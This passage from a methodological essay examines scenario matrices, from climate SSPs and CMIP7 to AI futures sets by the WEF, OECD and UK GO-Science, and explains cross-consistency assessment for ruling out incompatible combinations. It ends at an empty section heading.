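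One response to the problem is to use the proportion of successful runs as an indicator of the risk that a target is infeasible, an idea Rogelj and colleagues credit to later work, citing a 2015 paper by Riahi and others. The failure rate is zero for SSP1, 33 per cent for SSP2, 50 per cent for SSP5 and 67 per cent for SSP4. The one attempt under SSP3 failed.

The ranking is informative, but the percentages could easily have been different. If one more team had run SSP4 and solved it, the failure rate would have dropped from 67 to 50 per cent. The six models were also the ones whose teams took part, rather than a random sample. They all left out the same methods of carbon removal, so several could fail for a shared reason.

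A study can also compare two cells using only the models that solved both. In the made-up example, the average cost would then rise from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, which is at least the right direction. This comparison still leaves out the model in which the target was hardest to meet, so the study would need to report that model's failure beside the average.

### Seven scenarios in place of a grid

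The next round of climate scenarios relies less on the matrix. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates experiments by climate-modelling centres, and its ScenarioMIP group chooses the scenarios. Large climate models take a lot of computing time, so the set has to be small. The sixth round had eight scenarios, each named for its pathway and level of forcing, such as SSP1-1.9.

The seventh round has seven scenarios, which Van Vuuren and colleagues name after their emissions: High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative. The designers first described the path of emissions and then looked for a society that could produce it. The order mattered for High, because modelling teams found that SSP3 and SSP5 could both lead to similarly high emissions. The designers preferred SSP3 because its societies would find it harder to adapt and researchers could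 learn more from it about the effects of warming. In High-to-Low, emissions follow much the same path until mid-century, and carbon dioxide emissions then fall to net zero by 2100. That requires advanced technology and strong international institutions, so the designers used SSP5.

Working in this order means the designers don't have to explain an empty cell for every pathway that cannot produce a given result, but the set no longer shows which pathways would fail. The matrix still applies to how researchers will use the results, because the designers intend the climate simulations to be combined with many different accounts of society. It is still partly unclear how freely they can be combined. For example, planting forests to absorb carbon takes up land, and land use is also part of the account of society.

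In the new design, Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is not negligible. They describe plausibility as subjective and give no probabilities. The High scenario should be "as high as plausible" and the Very Low scenario "as low as plausible". They now regard the emissions in the old SSP5-8.5 scenario as implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower. None of these reasons makes the old scenario contradictory or physically impossible, and Van Vuuren and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

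*Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), reports that the highest scenario in the new set has lower emissions than the highest in previous sets, and that the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate may respond more strongly than expected.

The designers compared the fossil fuel use in High with the supply. It is considerably more than the world's reserves, the known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, but considerably less than total resources, which also include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract today. Treating reserves as a physical limit would have meant deleting the scenario, even though reserves grow when prices rise or technology improves.

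All seven scenarios also contain a deliberate causal inconsistency, because they assume that climate change does no damage to economies, farming or ecosystems. This is hardest to believe in High, where warming is greatest. The scenarios leave out the damage because other researchers will use them to calculate it, and would otherwise count it twice. The omission is defensible because the paper states it and says that its judgements of plausibility depend on it. A planner would be misusing High by treating it as a complete picture of the future.

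### Bringing AI into the pathways

The pathways may soon need a larger revision. A commentary in *One Earth*, summarised by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), calls for the SSPs to take better account of emerging technologies, especially AI. Its writers, who include SEI researchers and Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, argue that AI could affect every driver in the pathways and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

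AI is hard to add as a separate axis if it affects every driver. Three levels of AI progress would turn five pathways into 15, and six forcing levels would bring the total to 90 cells. Many of these would be difficult to interpret. SSP3, for example, includes slow technological development. If "technological development" includes AI, SSP3 contradicts any level of AI progress above that of human experts. If the phrase refers only to technology in general use, the cell could describe rival blocs that each build powerful systems and refuse to share them. Modellers would have to define the phrase before they could say whether the cell was infeasible.

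Scenario developers could instead write one account of AI into each existing pathway. This would keep the number of pathways at five, but each would have only one AI future. Rapid progress would fit most naturally in SSP5, where people put their trust in technology, and the set might then have no scenario that combines rapid progress with the deep inequality of SSP4. Either approach would require new model runs. Faster invention might allow more models to reach 1.9 W/m² under SSP5, while extra electricity demand might make models fail in cells they can now solve.

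## The argument against crossing independent axes

Climate researchers find empty cells when their models fail to fill them. AI scenario writers often have no such model. They cross two axes and write a story for each corner, and a good writer can produce a story for almost any corner, including one that could never happen. The argument against this practice runs as follows:

1. Planners choose axes because each is important and uncertain, not because the two are unrelated.
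2. The important uncertainties about AI affect one another.
3. A matrix gives every cell the same standing.
4. A matrix of AI futures can therefore spend scenarios on worlds that cannot exist and leave out likely ones.

A separate complaint is that two axes hide every other factor. It would apply even if the axes were perfectly independent.

### How planners choose the axes

The choice of axes matters because so many planners use the two-by-two matrix. Bishop, Hines and Collins observed in *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) that consultants had come to treat it as the default for all their scenario work. Futuribles and FoAM both tell planners to pick the axes by importance and uncertainty.

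*Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, 2023) sets out a typical version of the method in eight stages. Before ranking the forces, planners group causally related ones into clusters and keep the broadest and most critical. They give each cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes and use the two most uncertain clusters as the axes.

No stage tests whether the top two clusters affect each other. Grouping keeps forces that drive the same outcome in one cluster, so they don't end up on separate axes, but one cluster can still influence another. Derbyshire and colleagues give the example of a mining company supplying metals for electric-car batteries. One axis is electric-car sales in five years' time, from 20 million to 100 million. The other is the Bank of England's interest rate, from −2 to 15 per cent. A rate of 15 per cent would make car loans expensive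 in Britain, and if it reflected worldwide inflation, loans would probably be expensive elsewhere too. A story that combined 100 million sales with 15 per cent interest would then need an explanation, such as very cheap cars.

Some guides do recommend unrelated axes. The consultancy Mutomorro's *2x2 Scenario Matrix* specifies forces that are important, uncertain and not directly correlated. But its example crosses government funding for education with the adoption of digital learning tools. Schools buy such tools partly with government money, so the pair probably breaks the guide's rule against direct correlation. The first premise therefore describes common practice fairly, though planners could fix the fault by adding a stage.

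Derbyshire and colleagues address a different gap. Planners using the method are supposed to rank factors by uncertainty, but little has been written about what that means. They propose ranking factors by how incomplete the evidence is, an idea they take from the economist John Maynard Keynes. They borrow an example about a woman who is invited to bet on tennis. She knows both players in one match well and expects it to be close, but she knows nothing about the players in another. She might give every player a 50 per cent chance of winning, but her evidence about the first match is far more complete.

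Under this proposal, planners would choose the two factors with the least complete evidence, because they otherwise concentrate on familiar trends. Nokia, for instance, had a lot of evidence that its phones were better on the features customers then cared about. There was little evidence about whether touchscreen phones with internet access would succeed, and Apple took the market.

For AI, the proposal could make linked axes more common, because two factors may rank high due to the same gap in knowledge. Nobody knows how far algorithms can improve, which makes both future capability and future demand for computing power hard to predict. A planner who crossed these two factors would have two axes that depend on the same unknown. But poor evidence about two factors usually means poor evidence about the link between them, so the planner would also have less reason to call a corner impossible.

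### Links between the uncertainties about AI

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes several links of this kind. Besides the link from capability to compute through investment, it notes that progress in algorithms may depend on continued growth in compute, and that AI systems help write the code for their successors.

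Compute growth and capability are linked through investment. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of the compute used to train frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Four more years at that rate would multiply the cost by about 61 (2.8⁴). A scenario that combines continued compute growth with stalled capability therefore needs someone willing to pay about 61 times as much for a training run that brings little improvement. The scenario is possible, but its writer has to identify who might pay, such as a government in an arms race or a company with very profitable existing products.

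However, past correlations can break, and a matrix built without regard to them includes scenarios in which they do. From 2012 to 2023, most progress in generative AI came from larger models, more data and more training compute. In 2024 and 2025, developers also made progress by training models to reason and by letting them use more compute when answering questions. A forecaster who had deleted cells because they didn't fit the earlier pattern might have deleted one close to what happened.

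This reply is only a partial objection to the second premise. It is a good reason to keep a cell that someone wants to delete because of a trend. But the axes don't become independent when the link between them changes. The reply also gives no reason to keep a cell that is self-contradictory or breaks a physical limit.

### What a corner is for

The UNDP guide tells planners to turn each quadrant into a distinct scenario. Its example crosses the pace of technological adoption with social cohesion and gives each of the four scenarios a one-line description. The layout doesn't mark any scenario as more likely than another.

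Extreme levels make this worse. Suppose each extreme stands for the outermost tenth of an axis's possible outcomes, and the axes are independent. The four corners together then cover only 4 per cent of the probability (0.2 × 0.2), and no scenario describes the other 96 per cent. Derbyshire and colleagues would object to this literal reading, since they treat the extreme values as stand-ins for "low" and "high". The four quadrants then cover everything between the extremes, but a scenario written around the extremes may still be a poor guide to the middle.

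A low probability doesn't by itself discredit a scenario. Aalto and colleagues point out that the probability depends on how finely a study divides its axes, so the figure means little in isolation. A planner can still compare the probabilities of the corners within one matrix, but giving each corner equal space doesn't help with that.

Defenders of the matrix usually say that it is a device for thinking, not a model, so its layout implies nothing about likelihood. Research on how planners work gives this some support. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the scenario axes technique*, spent two years following professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. In theory, shared axes align people who hold different views. The researchers instead found three coexisting uses of the axes, as a "backbone", "building scaffold" or "foundation".

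The names "scaffold", "backbone" and "foundation" suggest different degrees of commitment to the grid. A scaffold is temporary, so futurists who use the axes in this way can drop a combination later. A backbone is permanent, so an impossible combination would stay in the set. A foundation is also permanent, but the stories built on it may not follow the grid's layout.

Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method: Grid or frames?*, also found that planners interpret the matrix in different ways, even within one school of scenario planning. If the matrix is a grid, each corner is a position on two scales, and it is fair to ask whether the world could reach it. The corners can also be read as frames, meaning four ways of looking at a situation, and a frame may be useful even if no future matches it.

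The defence depends on rejecting the third premise, that every cell has the same standing. It works in a workshop where everyone knows how they are using the axes, but it is much weaker for a published set, because readers see four cells of equal size and did not take part in the workshop.

### AI progress and workers' skills

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds its scenarios for 2030 by crossing the pace of AI progress with the readiness of the workforce. The Forum calls the results "four plausible futures", which is a claim about the world, so it can't rely entirely on the defence that a matrix is only a thinking tool.

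| Corner | AI progress | Skills | Regulation | Investment in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | exponential | widespread | lags behind the technology | rises rapidly |
| Age of Displacement | exponential | limited | competition makes restrictions untenable | rises rapidly |
| Co-Pilot Economy | incremental | widespread | rules multiply but differ between countries | AI bubble bursts |
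| Stalled Progress | incremental | limited | many regulators tighten the rules | AI valuations fall |

In Supercharged Progress, a radical redesign of education and training lets workers adapt quickly, and some come to oversee hundreds of "digital employees". The Forum published the scenario in January 2026, so the redesign would have about four years to take effect. Regulators and social safety nets struggle to keep up. Unless companies did most of the training, governments would have to reform education very quickly while adapting regulation and safety nets slowly. That combination is logically possible, but the scenario needs a reason for the difference.

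The levels in the Age of Displacement reinforce each other. Businesses that can't find skilled staff automate instead. Automation becomes much cheaper than retraining, so fewer people retrain and the shortage continues. Technology takes over more than half of all tasks, and close to 90 per cent in the most exposed sectors.

The Co-Pilot Economy is a less obvious combination. Investors lose faith in AI and the most advanced companies lose their funding, yet AI skills become as common as digital skills were in the early 2020s. The Forum attributes the spread of skills to investment in training, prompted by early job losses. That could happen, but AI would have to be disruptive enough to frighten workers and employers while still disappointing investors enough to burst a bubble.

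The Stalled Progress scenario does not depend on such a balance. Workers lack the skills to use AI well, so applications remain unreliable, people grow sceptical and productivity gains fail to appear. Few workers would then bother to train.

Both scenarios with limited skills can therefore sustain themselves, while both with widespread skills depend on a large early effort in training. The Forum gives all four the same space. Its stories are also inconsistent about how the axes affect each other. AI that displaces workers leads to more training in the Co-Pilot Economy and to less in the Age of Displacement, so a planner would struggle to decide whether the axes are positively or negatively correlated.

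Workforce readiness is linked to AI progress partly by definition. The Forum measures readiness by whether workers have the skills for an AI-driven economy, and those skills change as AI advances. A training programme that prepares workers for slow progress could leave them unprepared for fast progress. The Forum also notes that there is no standard global measure of AI literacy, so nobody can say where the world is on the readiness axis today.

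None of the four corners is clearly impossible, so the objection that crossing axes produces worlds that cannot exist doesn't apply well to this matrix. The objection that it leaves out likely worlds applies better. Regulation varies between the corners even though it isn't an axis, and no corner combines rapid progress with effective limits. Both corners with slow progress include a fall in the value of AI companies, so the set has no scenario in which progress is gradual and these companies keep their value.

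These gaps affect the advice. The Forum recommends nine "no-regret" strategies that should help a business in any of the four futures, including investment in workflows built around AI agents. A company that followed this advice might regret it if AI advanced quickly and governments restricted what agents could do, but none of the four scenarios describes that combination.

### Safety and access

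The OECD used a matrix in October 2024, when its Global Strategy Group discussed the future of AI governance. It invited member and non-member governments and representatives of business and trade unions, and the discussion focused especially on emerging and developing economies (OECD, 2024).

The axes were safety and responsibility on one side, and inclusion and access on the other. The OECD chose them to reflect the major strands of the global policy debate, which is a different test from importance and uncertainty. Each axis has a good end and a bad end, so the corners come already ranked. (The examples below are illustrations and not the OECD's own.)

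- **Safety and access:** The OECD calls this the ideal scenario, in which AI is trustworthy and benefits everyone.
- **Safety at the expense of access:** Governments might demand tests that only large companies in rich countries can afford.
- **Access at the expense of safety:** Anyone might be able to download powerful models that nobody has checked.
- **Neither:** In this worst case, a few companies might rush out unsafe systems and keep most of the benefits.

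The two mixed corners imply that safety and access compete, but in the ideal corner governments have both. This is consistent only if something eases the conflict, such as rich countries paying for poorer ones to use well-tested systems. If nothing could ease it, the ideal corner would be infeasible.

Capability is on neither axis, though it affects both. Governments could probably combine safety with wide access if AI systems remained weak, but they would find it much harder if anyone could download a system that could help build a weapon.

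The scenarios' equal standing is less of a problem in this matrix, because readers are unlikely to mistake "ideal" and "worst case" for forecasts of equal weight. But the governments at the meeting can influence both axes, at least collectively. The corners therefore describe how well their policies might turn out, which makes them less useful for testing those policies against events that governments don't control.

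The OECD also considered factors outside its matrix. It described its method as "guided by, but not limited to" a matrix, which resembles using the matrix as a scaffold. Participants discussed two further themes under every scenario. One was what AI innovation could do for growth, work and the environment, and the other was competitive markets and shifts in global power. They could also draw on the work of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. According to the OECD (2025), the group's scenarios were a key input to the meeting, and it had identified more than 100 potential benefits, risks and policy imperatives in its first year.

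FoAM suggests another repair, which is to draw several two-axis matrices when more than three factors matter. Derbyshire and colleagues describe a procedure in which planners add detail to each corner from everything they have discussed, so a factor can enter a story without being an axis. This only partly answers the complaint that two axes hide every other factor. The factor appears in the story, as regulation does in the Forum's stories, but readers never see it vary while the axes stay the same.

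### The case for keeping odd corners

Writers may learn something even from a corner that could not happen. To make the Co-Pilot Economy work, the Forum had to explain why people would learn to use a disappointing technology, and its explanation reveals an assumption about what drives training. One can accept all three premises and still deny that a scenario about an impossible world is wasted. This defence holds for the scenario's writers, but readers benefit only if the study includes what the writers learned. The writers could instead work through the impossible corner in a draft, publish the assumption it exposed and use the scenario's place in the set for a more likely future.

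A second defence of crossing axes is that planners who delete "impossible" cells early may delete the surprises that scenarios are supposed to prepare them for. Derbyshire and colleagues quote a warning from Ramirez and Wilkinson that planners rush to relieve the anxiety of uncertainty, and use probability or plausibility to stop an inquiry they should be opening up. Shell avoided probabilities in its scenarios of the 1970s and 1980s for a related reason. Assigning probabilities requires a complete list of outcomes, and Shell's planners did not believe they could write one.

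This defence doesn't dispute the premises either. It is a strong argument against deleting a cell because it feels unlikely, but it gives no reason to keep a cell whose wording contradicts itself, since such a cell can't come as a surprise. It also counts against the matrix, which allows only four combinations of the chosen factors. A surprise from a factor that nobody put on an axis will appear in a story only if a writer happens to think of it.

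### Four scenarios in order of pace

Hobbs and colleagues avoided crossing axes altogether. Their four scenarios for 2030 differ in how fast AI progresses.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | What they need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | tasks that take a person hours, with reliability problems | detailed instructions, context and review |
| Progress Slows | well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | clearly defined tasks and review of important decisions |
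| Progress Continues | many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month | general directions and limits |
| Progress Accelerates | cognitive tasks as well as people or better | collaboration where necessary |

They assign no probabilities to the four scenarios and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of them. The evidence ends in October 2025, so someone reading a year later has to move the starting point forward.

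With one axis, each scenario has only one level, so levels cannot conflict. The writers choose a pace of AI progress and then work out what compute, algorithms and investment would produce it, so the links between these factors become part of the explanation. The stories can still contain mistakes, but the procedure does not require a story for every combination of factors.

The drawback of ordering scenarios by capability alone is that one scenario can stand for several different worlds. In Progress Stalls, current methods reach fundamental limits and no major invention replaces them. An enforced cap on compute could also stop progress, but the methods would still work, and a developer who evaded the cap could move ahead. A government would need inspectors only in the world with the cap. In the 27-cell example, this ordering would leave three scenarios, each standing for nine combinations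 of compute growth and policy.

A single order also assumes that different abilities improve together. Hobbs and colleagues describe AI with nine indicators, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, each on a scale from one to five. These allow 1,953,125 profiles (5⁹), and the four scenarios cover only four of them. To relax the assumption, Hobbs and colleagues add two variants of each scenario, such as "Digital Only AI" for Progress Continues and "Simple Robots" for Progress Slows. The resulting 12 profiles are still manageable, and the writers could choose each one because it made sense.

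The largest omission from the scenarios is policy. Hobbs and colleagues treat regulation, public opinion and geopolitics as background that could speed up or slow down progress, and they refer readers to the OECD's 2024 work on governance for more detail. The OECD presents the four scenarios as a baseline for analysing future developments and their impacts, but a government that wants to know how its safety rules would cope with rapid progress would itself have to combine the two OECD sets. Four levels of pace and four kinds of governance make 16 combinations, and the government would again have to work out which could occur.

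## Ruling out inconsistent pairs: morphological analysis

If a government crosses the OECD's four speeds of AI progress with four kinds of governance, it can read all 16 combinations and strike out the ones that make no sense. With thousands of combinations, that takes too long. In general morphological analysis, the modern form of Zwicky's method, the analyst judges pairs of levels instead. If two levels cannot occur in the same future, any combinations that contain both are infeasible, and the analyst can delete them without reading them.

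Tom Ritchey, who developed the method at Sweden's defence research agency, calls this step cross-consistency assessment. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the axes and give each a few levels.
2. List every pair of levels from different axes.
3. Ask of each pair whether both levels could be true in the same future. The question is not whether one causes the other, or whether the pair is likely.
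4. Delete every cell that contains an incompatible pair.
5. Read the surviving cells in full and choose scenarios from them. If almost everything or almost nothing has survived, go back and redefine the levels.

Ritchey accepts two main grounds for rejecting a pair: the levels contradict each other, or experience suggests that they can't coexist. An analyst may also reject a pair because it is unacceptable, but Ritchey wants such cases clearly labelled. (Rhyne's version, Field Anomaly Relaxation, goes on to arrange the survivors in time.)

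Multiplying the numbers of levels for each pair of axes and adding the products gives the number of level pairs. Five axes with two levels each form 10 pairs of axes, each with 2 × 2 = 4 level pairs, for a total of 40.

| Axes and levels | Cells | Pairs to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 axes, 3 levels each | 27 | 27 |
| 5 axes, 2 levels each | 32 | 40 |
| 9 axes, 2 levels each | 512 | 144 |
| 6 axes, 5 levels each | 15,625 | 375 |

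Checking pairs instead of cells saves a lot of work on big grids. A tenth two-level axis would double the 512 cells to 1,024 but add only 36 pairs. It saves no work on small grids, and with five two-level axes it would be quicker to read the cells. Even there, checking pairs gives a reason for each deletion, and a reader who disagrees can restore one pair and see which cells return.

### Three barred pairs in the 27-cell example

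In the 27-cell example, each barred pair removes three cells, one for each level of the third axis, or fewer if an earlier barred pair has already removed some of them. Barring three pairs that an analyst might propose reduces the grid to 20 cells.

| Barred pair | Cells newly deleted | Cells left | What the bar assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced cap, fivefold growth | 3 | 24 | the cap is too low for a 625-fold increase |
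| 1.5-fold growth, capability above experts | 3 | 21 | algorithms can't make up for slow growth in compute |
| Enforced cap, capability above experts | 1 | 20 | algorithms can't make up for what the cap takes away |

The first exclusion depends on the level of the cap. A cap at 100 times the compute of today's largest training run would rule out fivefold annual growth but allow threefold growth, which reaches 81 times today's level after four years. A cap at ten times would also rule out threefold growth and leave 18 cells.

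An analyst who expects algorithms to become three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier simple model, should not apply the second bar.

The third bar also rests on an assumption about algorithms, and this one is harder to defend. The earlier bars have already deleted two of its three cells, so it removes only the one with threefold growth, an enforced cap and capability above the experts. But the grid keeps the cell that differs only in having no binding limit, and compute grows 81-fold in both. If better algorithms can supply the rest of the capability gain without a cap, they should be able to do so with one, unless the cap also slows progress in algorithms, perhaps by preventing the large experiments that lead to better methods. An analyst who can't name such an effect should drop the third bar and keep 21 cells.

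A judge can easily make the mistake of assuming a value for a third axis when assessing a pair. For example, "enforced cap" and "above experts" look incompatible because the judge imagines the cap holding compute down, but the pair doesn't specify how fast compute grows.

### Conflicts among three levels

Judging pairs can also let through an impossible cell. Suppose a study divides the world into three blocs and has an axis for each bloc's share of global AI compute, with two levels, "at least 40 per cent" and "less than 40 per cent". Any two blocs can each hold at least 40 per cent, so every pair of levels is consistent, but all three cannot, because their shares would total at least 120 per cent.

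Any two blocs can each have at least 40 per cent, since that leaves up to 20 per cent for the third. The other pairs are possible too, so all 12 pairs pass and all eight cells remain. One of these cells is impossible, because it gives all three blocs at least 40 per cent, for a total of at least 120 per cent. The judges assessed every pair correctly, so taking more care would not have ruled it out.

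The same thing can happen whenever several axes draw on one limited resource, such as electricity, money or chips. A country might have enough electricity for any two of a large training run, AI in every business and a fleet of electric cars, but not for all three.

One remedy is to judge triplets as well as pairs, but the number of judgements grows quickly. Nine two-level axes have 672 triplets of levels, more than their 512 cells. In the example of the blocs, it would be simpler to replace the three axes with one that records which blocs have at least 40 per cent. It would have seven levels (no bloc, any one of the three or any two of them), none of which is the impossible case. Otherwise the analyst has to catch such conflicts when reading the remaining combinations, which is a good reason not to skip the last step of the procedure.

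### Judges and scores

The number of surviving cells depends on who judges the pairs. In the 27-cell example, a scaling maximalist might add a fourth bar, on fivefold growth with modest capability, which would delete two more cells and leave 18. A paradigm shift advocate, who expects new inventions to matter more than compute, might accept only the first bar and keep 24. A panel of these two would leave 18 cells if one objection is enough to bar a pair, or 24 if both must agree. A study that uses a panel should therefore publish its voting rule.

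Wrongly barring compatible pairs removes a larger share of feasible cells as the number of axes grows, because a cell survives only if all of its pairs are allowed. A cell has three pairs with three axes, 10 with five and 36 with nine. If judges wrongly bar 2 per cent of compatible pairs, and their errors are independent, a feasible cell has a 94 per cent chance of surviving with three axes (0.98³), 82 per cent with five and 48 per cent with nine.

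Grades let a judge express doubt instead of answering yes or no. In one 2024 study, researchers used a language model to help score 20 pairs from 0 to 3. A language model can score a long list of pairs quickly, but it has learned from much the same writing as the experts, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right.

Grades also create the problem of how to combine them. Suppose 0 means that two levels are incompatible and 3 means that they support each other. The cell with 1.5-fold growth, an enforced cap and capability above the experts might score 3 for growth and cap (the cap explains the slow growth), 0 for growth and capability, and 1 for cap and capability. The cell with fivefold growth, licensing and modest capability might score 1, 1 and 2. Both add up to 4, although the first contains an incompatible pair, so it is safer to judge each cell by its lowest score.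 The analyst still has to choose a cut-off. Excluding pairs that score 1 would also delete the second cell, which is close to what the more sceptical paradigm shift advocates expect.

A survey can reach more experts than a workshop. *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2023) reports a survey of experts in the public and private sectors on the likelihood and impact of AI developments. Such ratings can help a study choose its levels, but they can't replace judgements about pairs. Experts might rate fivefold growth and a strict cap as equally likely because they expect one or the other, but not both.

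### The UK's five scenarios from 2023

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023 for officials to test policies against. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), more than 70 experts contributed, and the team worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The team identified 27 uncertainties through workshops and desk research, then grouped them into five axes, each with two extremes.

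| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | gradual improvement under human oversight | systems that act without human input and improve themselves |
| Access | large technology companies control the models | start-ups and open-source developers compete |
| Safety | safety measures fall behind | safety measures keep pace |
| Use | AI plays a smaller part in daily life | AI is part of many daily activities |
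| Global cooperation | countries withhold resources and their rules diverge | countries share resources and align their rules |

Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. The team tested each end against every other and removed the combinations that were "particularly implausible or incoherent", which left 13. Experts then voted to help identify five that were diverse and interesting enough for the final set.

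The methodology chapter doesn't list the 19 combinations the team removed or the pairs that ruled them out. Readers can't infer the pairs from the number of combinations left, because many different sets of barred pairs would leave 13. For example, barring one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, and barring four pairs that overlap in the right way leaves exactly 13.

GO-Science provides some indirect evidence. For each end of each axis, it notes which other ends the workshop experts considered "most strongly coherent" with that end. For example, they linked high capability with controlled access because large companies would probably have driven the progress, with poor safety because regulation tends to lag, and with low cooperation because countries might start an arms race.

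The table compares the final five scenarios with these notes. A pair counts as "favoured" if the experts linked its two ends, and as "against" if they linked one of those ends with the opposite end of the other axis. A score of 3 is in the middle of an axis, so a pair that includes one counts as neither.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Pairs favoured | Pairs against |
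|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The AI Disappoints scenario has no favoured pairs and four that contradict the experts' expectations. The experts thought, for instance, that slow progress would let open-source developers catch up and that safe systems would be used more. The scenario is still plausible. Weak systems may be both safe and little used because they can't do much. The link between safety and use holds if the systems are useful, which a third axis covers.

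In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, the only pair that seems inconsistent is high capability with open access, which also makes the scenario interesting. Open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents, and the large companies take a few weeks to catch up. Because the pair could come about this way, it is surprising but not infeasible.

The team can't have treated the experts' links as bans on the opposite pairs, because that would have eliminated every combination. The experts linked both high and low capability with poor safety, so good safety would be ruled out. They linked high cooperation with good safety, so cooperation would have to be low. They linked low cooperation with high capability, and high capability with controlled access, so access would have to be controlled. But they linked controlled access with high cooperation, which would already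 be ruled out. The experts were describing tendencies, which can conflict without making a future impossible.

Eight combinations passed the test but did not make the final five. A panel can choose five scenarios from 13 in 1,287 ways, so the vote had a large effect on the published set. Someone who sees only the final five can't tell these eight from the 19 that the team considered implausible.

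GO-Science also excluded some futures because of the set's purpose. It assumed no new action by the UK government and deliberately left out largely favourable scenarios, since most of the experts thought a good outcome would require policy. It says this doesn't make a more positive future implausible. No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, but an official would be wrong to conclude from this that greater cooperation is infeasible.

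### The 2026 update

The government published a replacement, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It keeps the general method, for which it cites Ritchey, but has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5, so the full grid has 15,625 cells. The methodology chapter repeats the figures of 32 and 13 for the old set but gives no equivalent figures for the new one. Many of the old themes return, so the team probably revised the earlier scenarios rather than choosing five new ones from the larger grid.

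In 2023 the access axis also covered constraints, such as shortages of chips and data. The new set moves these to the capability axis, with which they have "a more direct correlation", so a scenario writer no longer has to check a shortage on one axis against rapid progress on another. However, the capability score alone doesn't show why progress is slow. In Slow Burn the causes include the limits of current methods and too little good data for specialised work, while in Open Frontier conflict has disrupted the supply of chips.

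The other change separates how AI affects jobs (labour displacement) from how widely people use it (adoption). A scenario can then combine wide adoption with little displacement, as Augmented Growth does. The separation also creates pairs that need to be ruled out. For example, systems with the lowest level of adoption could hardly cause the highest level of displacement.

The five scenarios fall under three capability trajectories. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the first, matches most people at most cognitive tasks in the second, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in the third. The scores below come from the headings of the scenario narratives. The descriptions of the accompanying charts give different scores in a few places.

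| Trajectory | Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Progress slows | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Progress continues | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
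| Progress takes off | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative. A capability score of 1 still means systems much more capable than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. So no scenario covers a future in which capability stays where it is today.

GO-Science generally assumes that higher capability drives higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. The scores mostly follow this assumption. The five scenarios form ten pairs, and the capability scores differ in eight of them. In six of those eight, the more capable scenario also has higher adoption. The two exceptions both involve Take-Off, which ties with Augmented Growth on adoption at 4 and has lower adoption than Transformation Economy despite its higher capability.

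The Take-Off narrative gives some reasons for its lower score. Compute shortages limit adoption somewhat, and the public can use only systems about six months behind the best. But access is even more concentrated in Transformation Economy, where two US companies develop the leading systems, and adoption there still reaches 5. A one-point difference on a coarse scale may not mean much. The scores also can't confirm that capability drives adoption, because the team wrote the scenarios with that assumption in mind.

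More importantly, the assumption excludes scenarios that combine high capability with lower adoption. None of the three scenarios with capability of 3 or more has adoption below 4. GO-Science acknowledges that the combination is possible, for example if access were heavily restricted or if organisations, laws and culture hindered adoption, and that it could mean less labour displacement. The 2023 set did include such a scenario. Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, although "use" then covered more than adoption does now. An employment department that relied on the new set could prepare for mass displacement and never consider a future in which very capable systems spread slowly.

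Take-Off is the only scenario with the fastest progress, and it has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. An official who finds that a policy fails in Take-Off will struggle to tell whether fast progress or poor security caused the failure. The 2023 scenario Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge combined top capability with a safety score of 4. Adding a second scenario with better security under the third trajectory would again let officials compare outcomes at the same speed of progress.

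In other respects, the set keeps combinations that a strict judge might have removed. The 2023 experts linked good safety with high cooperation, but Transformation Economy scores 4 for security and 1 for cooperation. In that scenario, technical research makes systems behave mostly as their operators intend, though nobody can enforce the same standards worldwide. Grouping scenarios by capability helps because each of the first two trajectories contains two quite different worlds. The OECD's single ordering is weaker in this respect because it has one main scenario for each pace of progress.

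### Nine yes-or-no parameters

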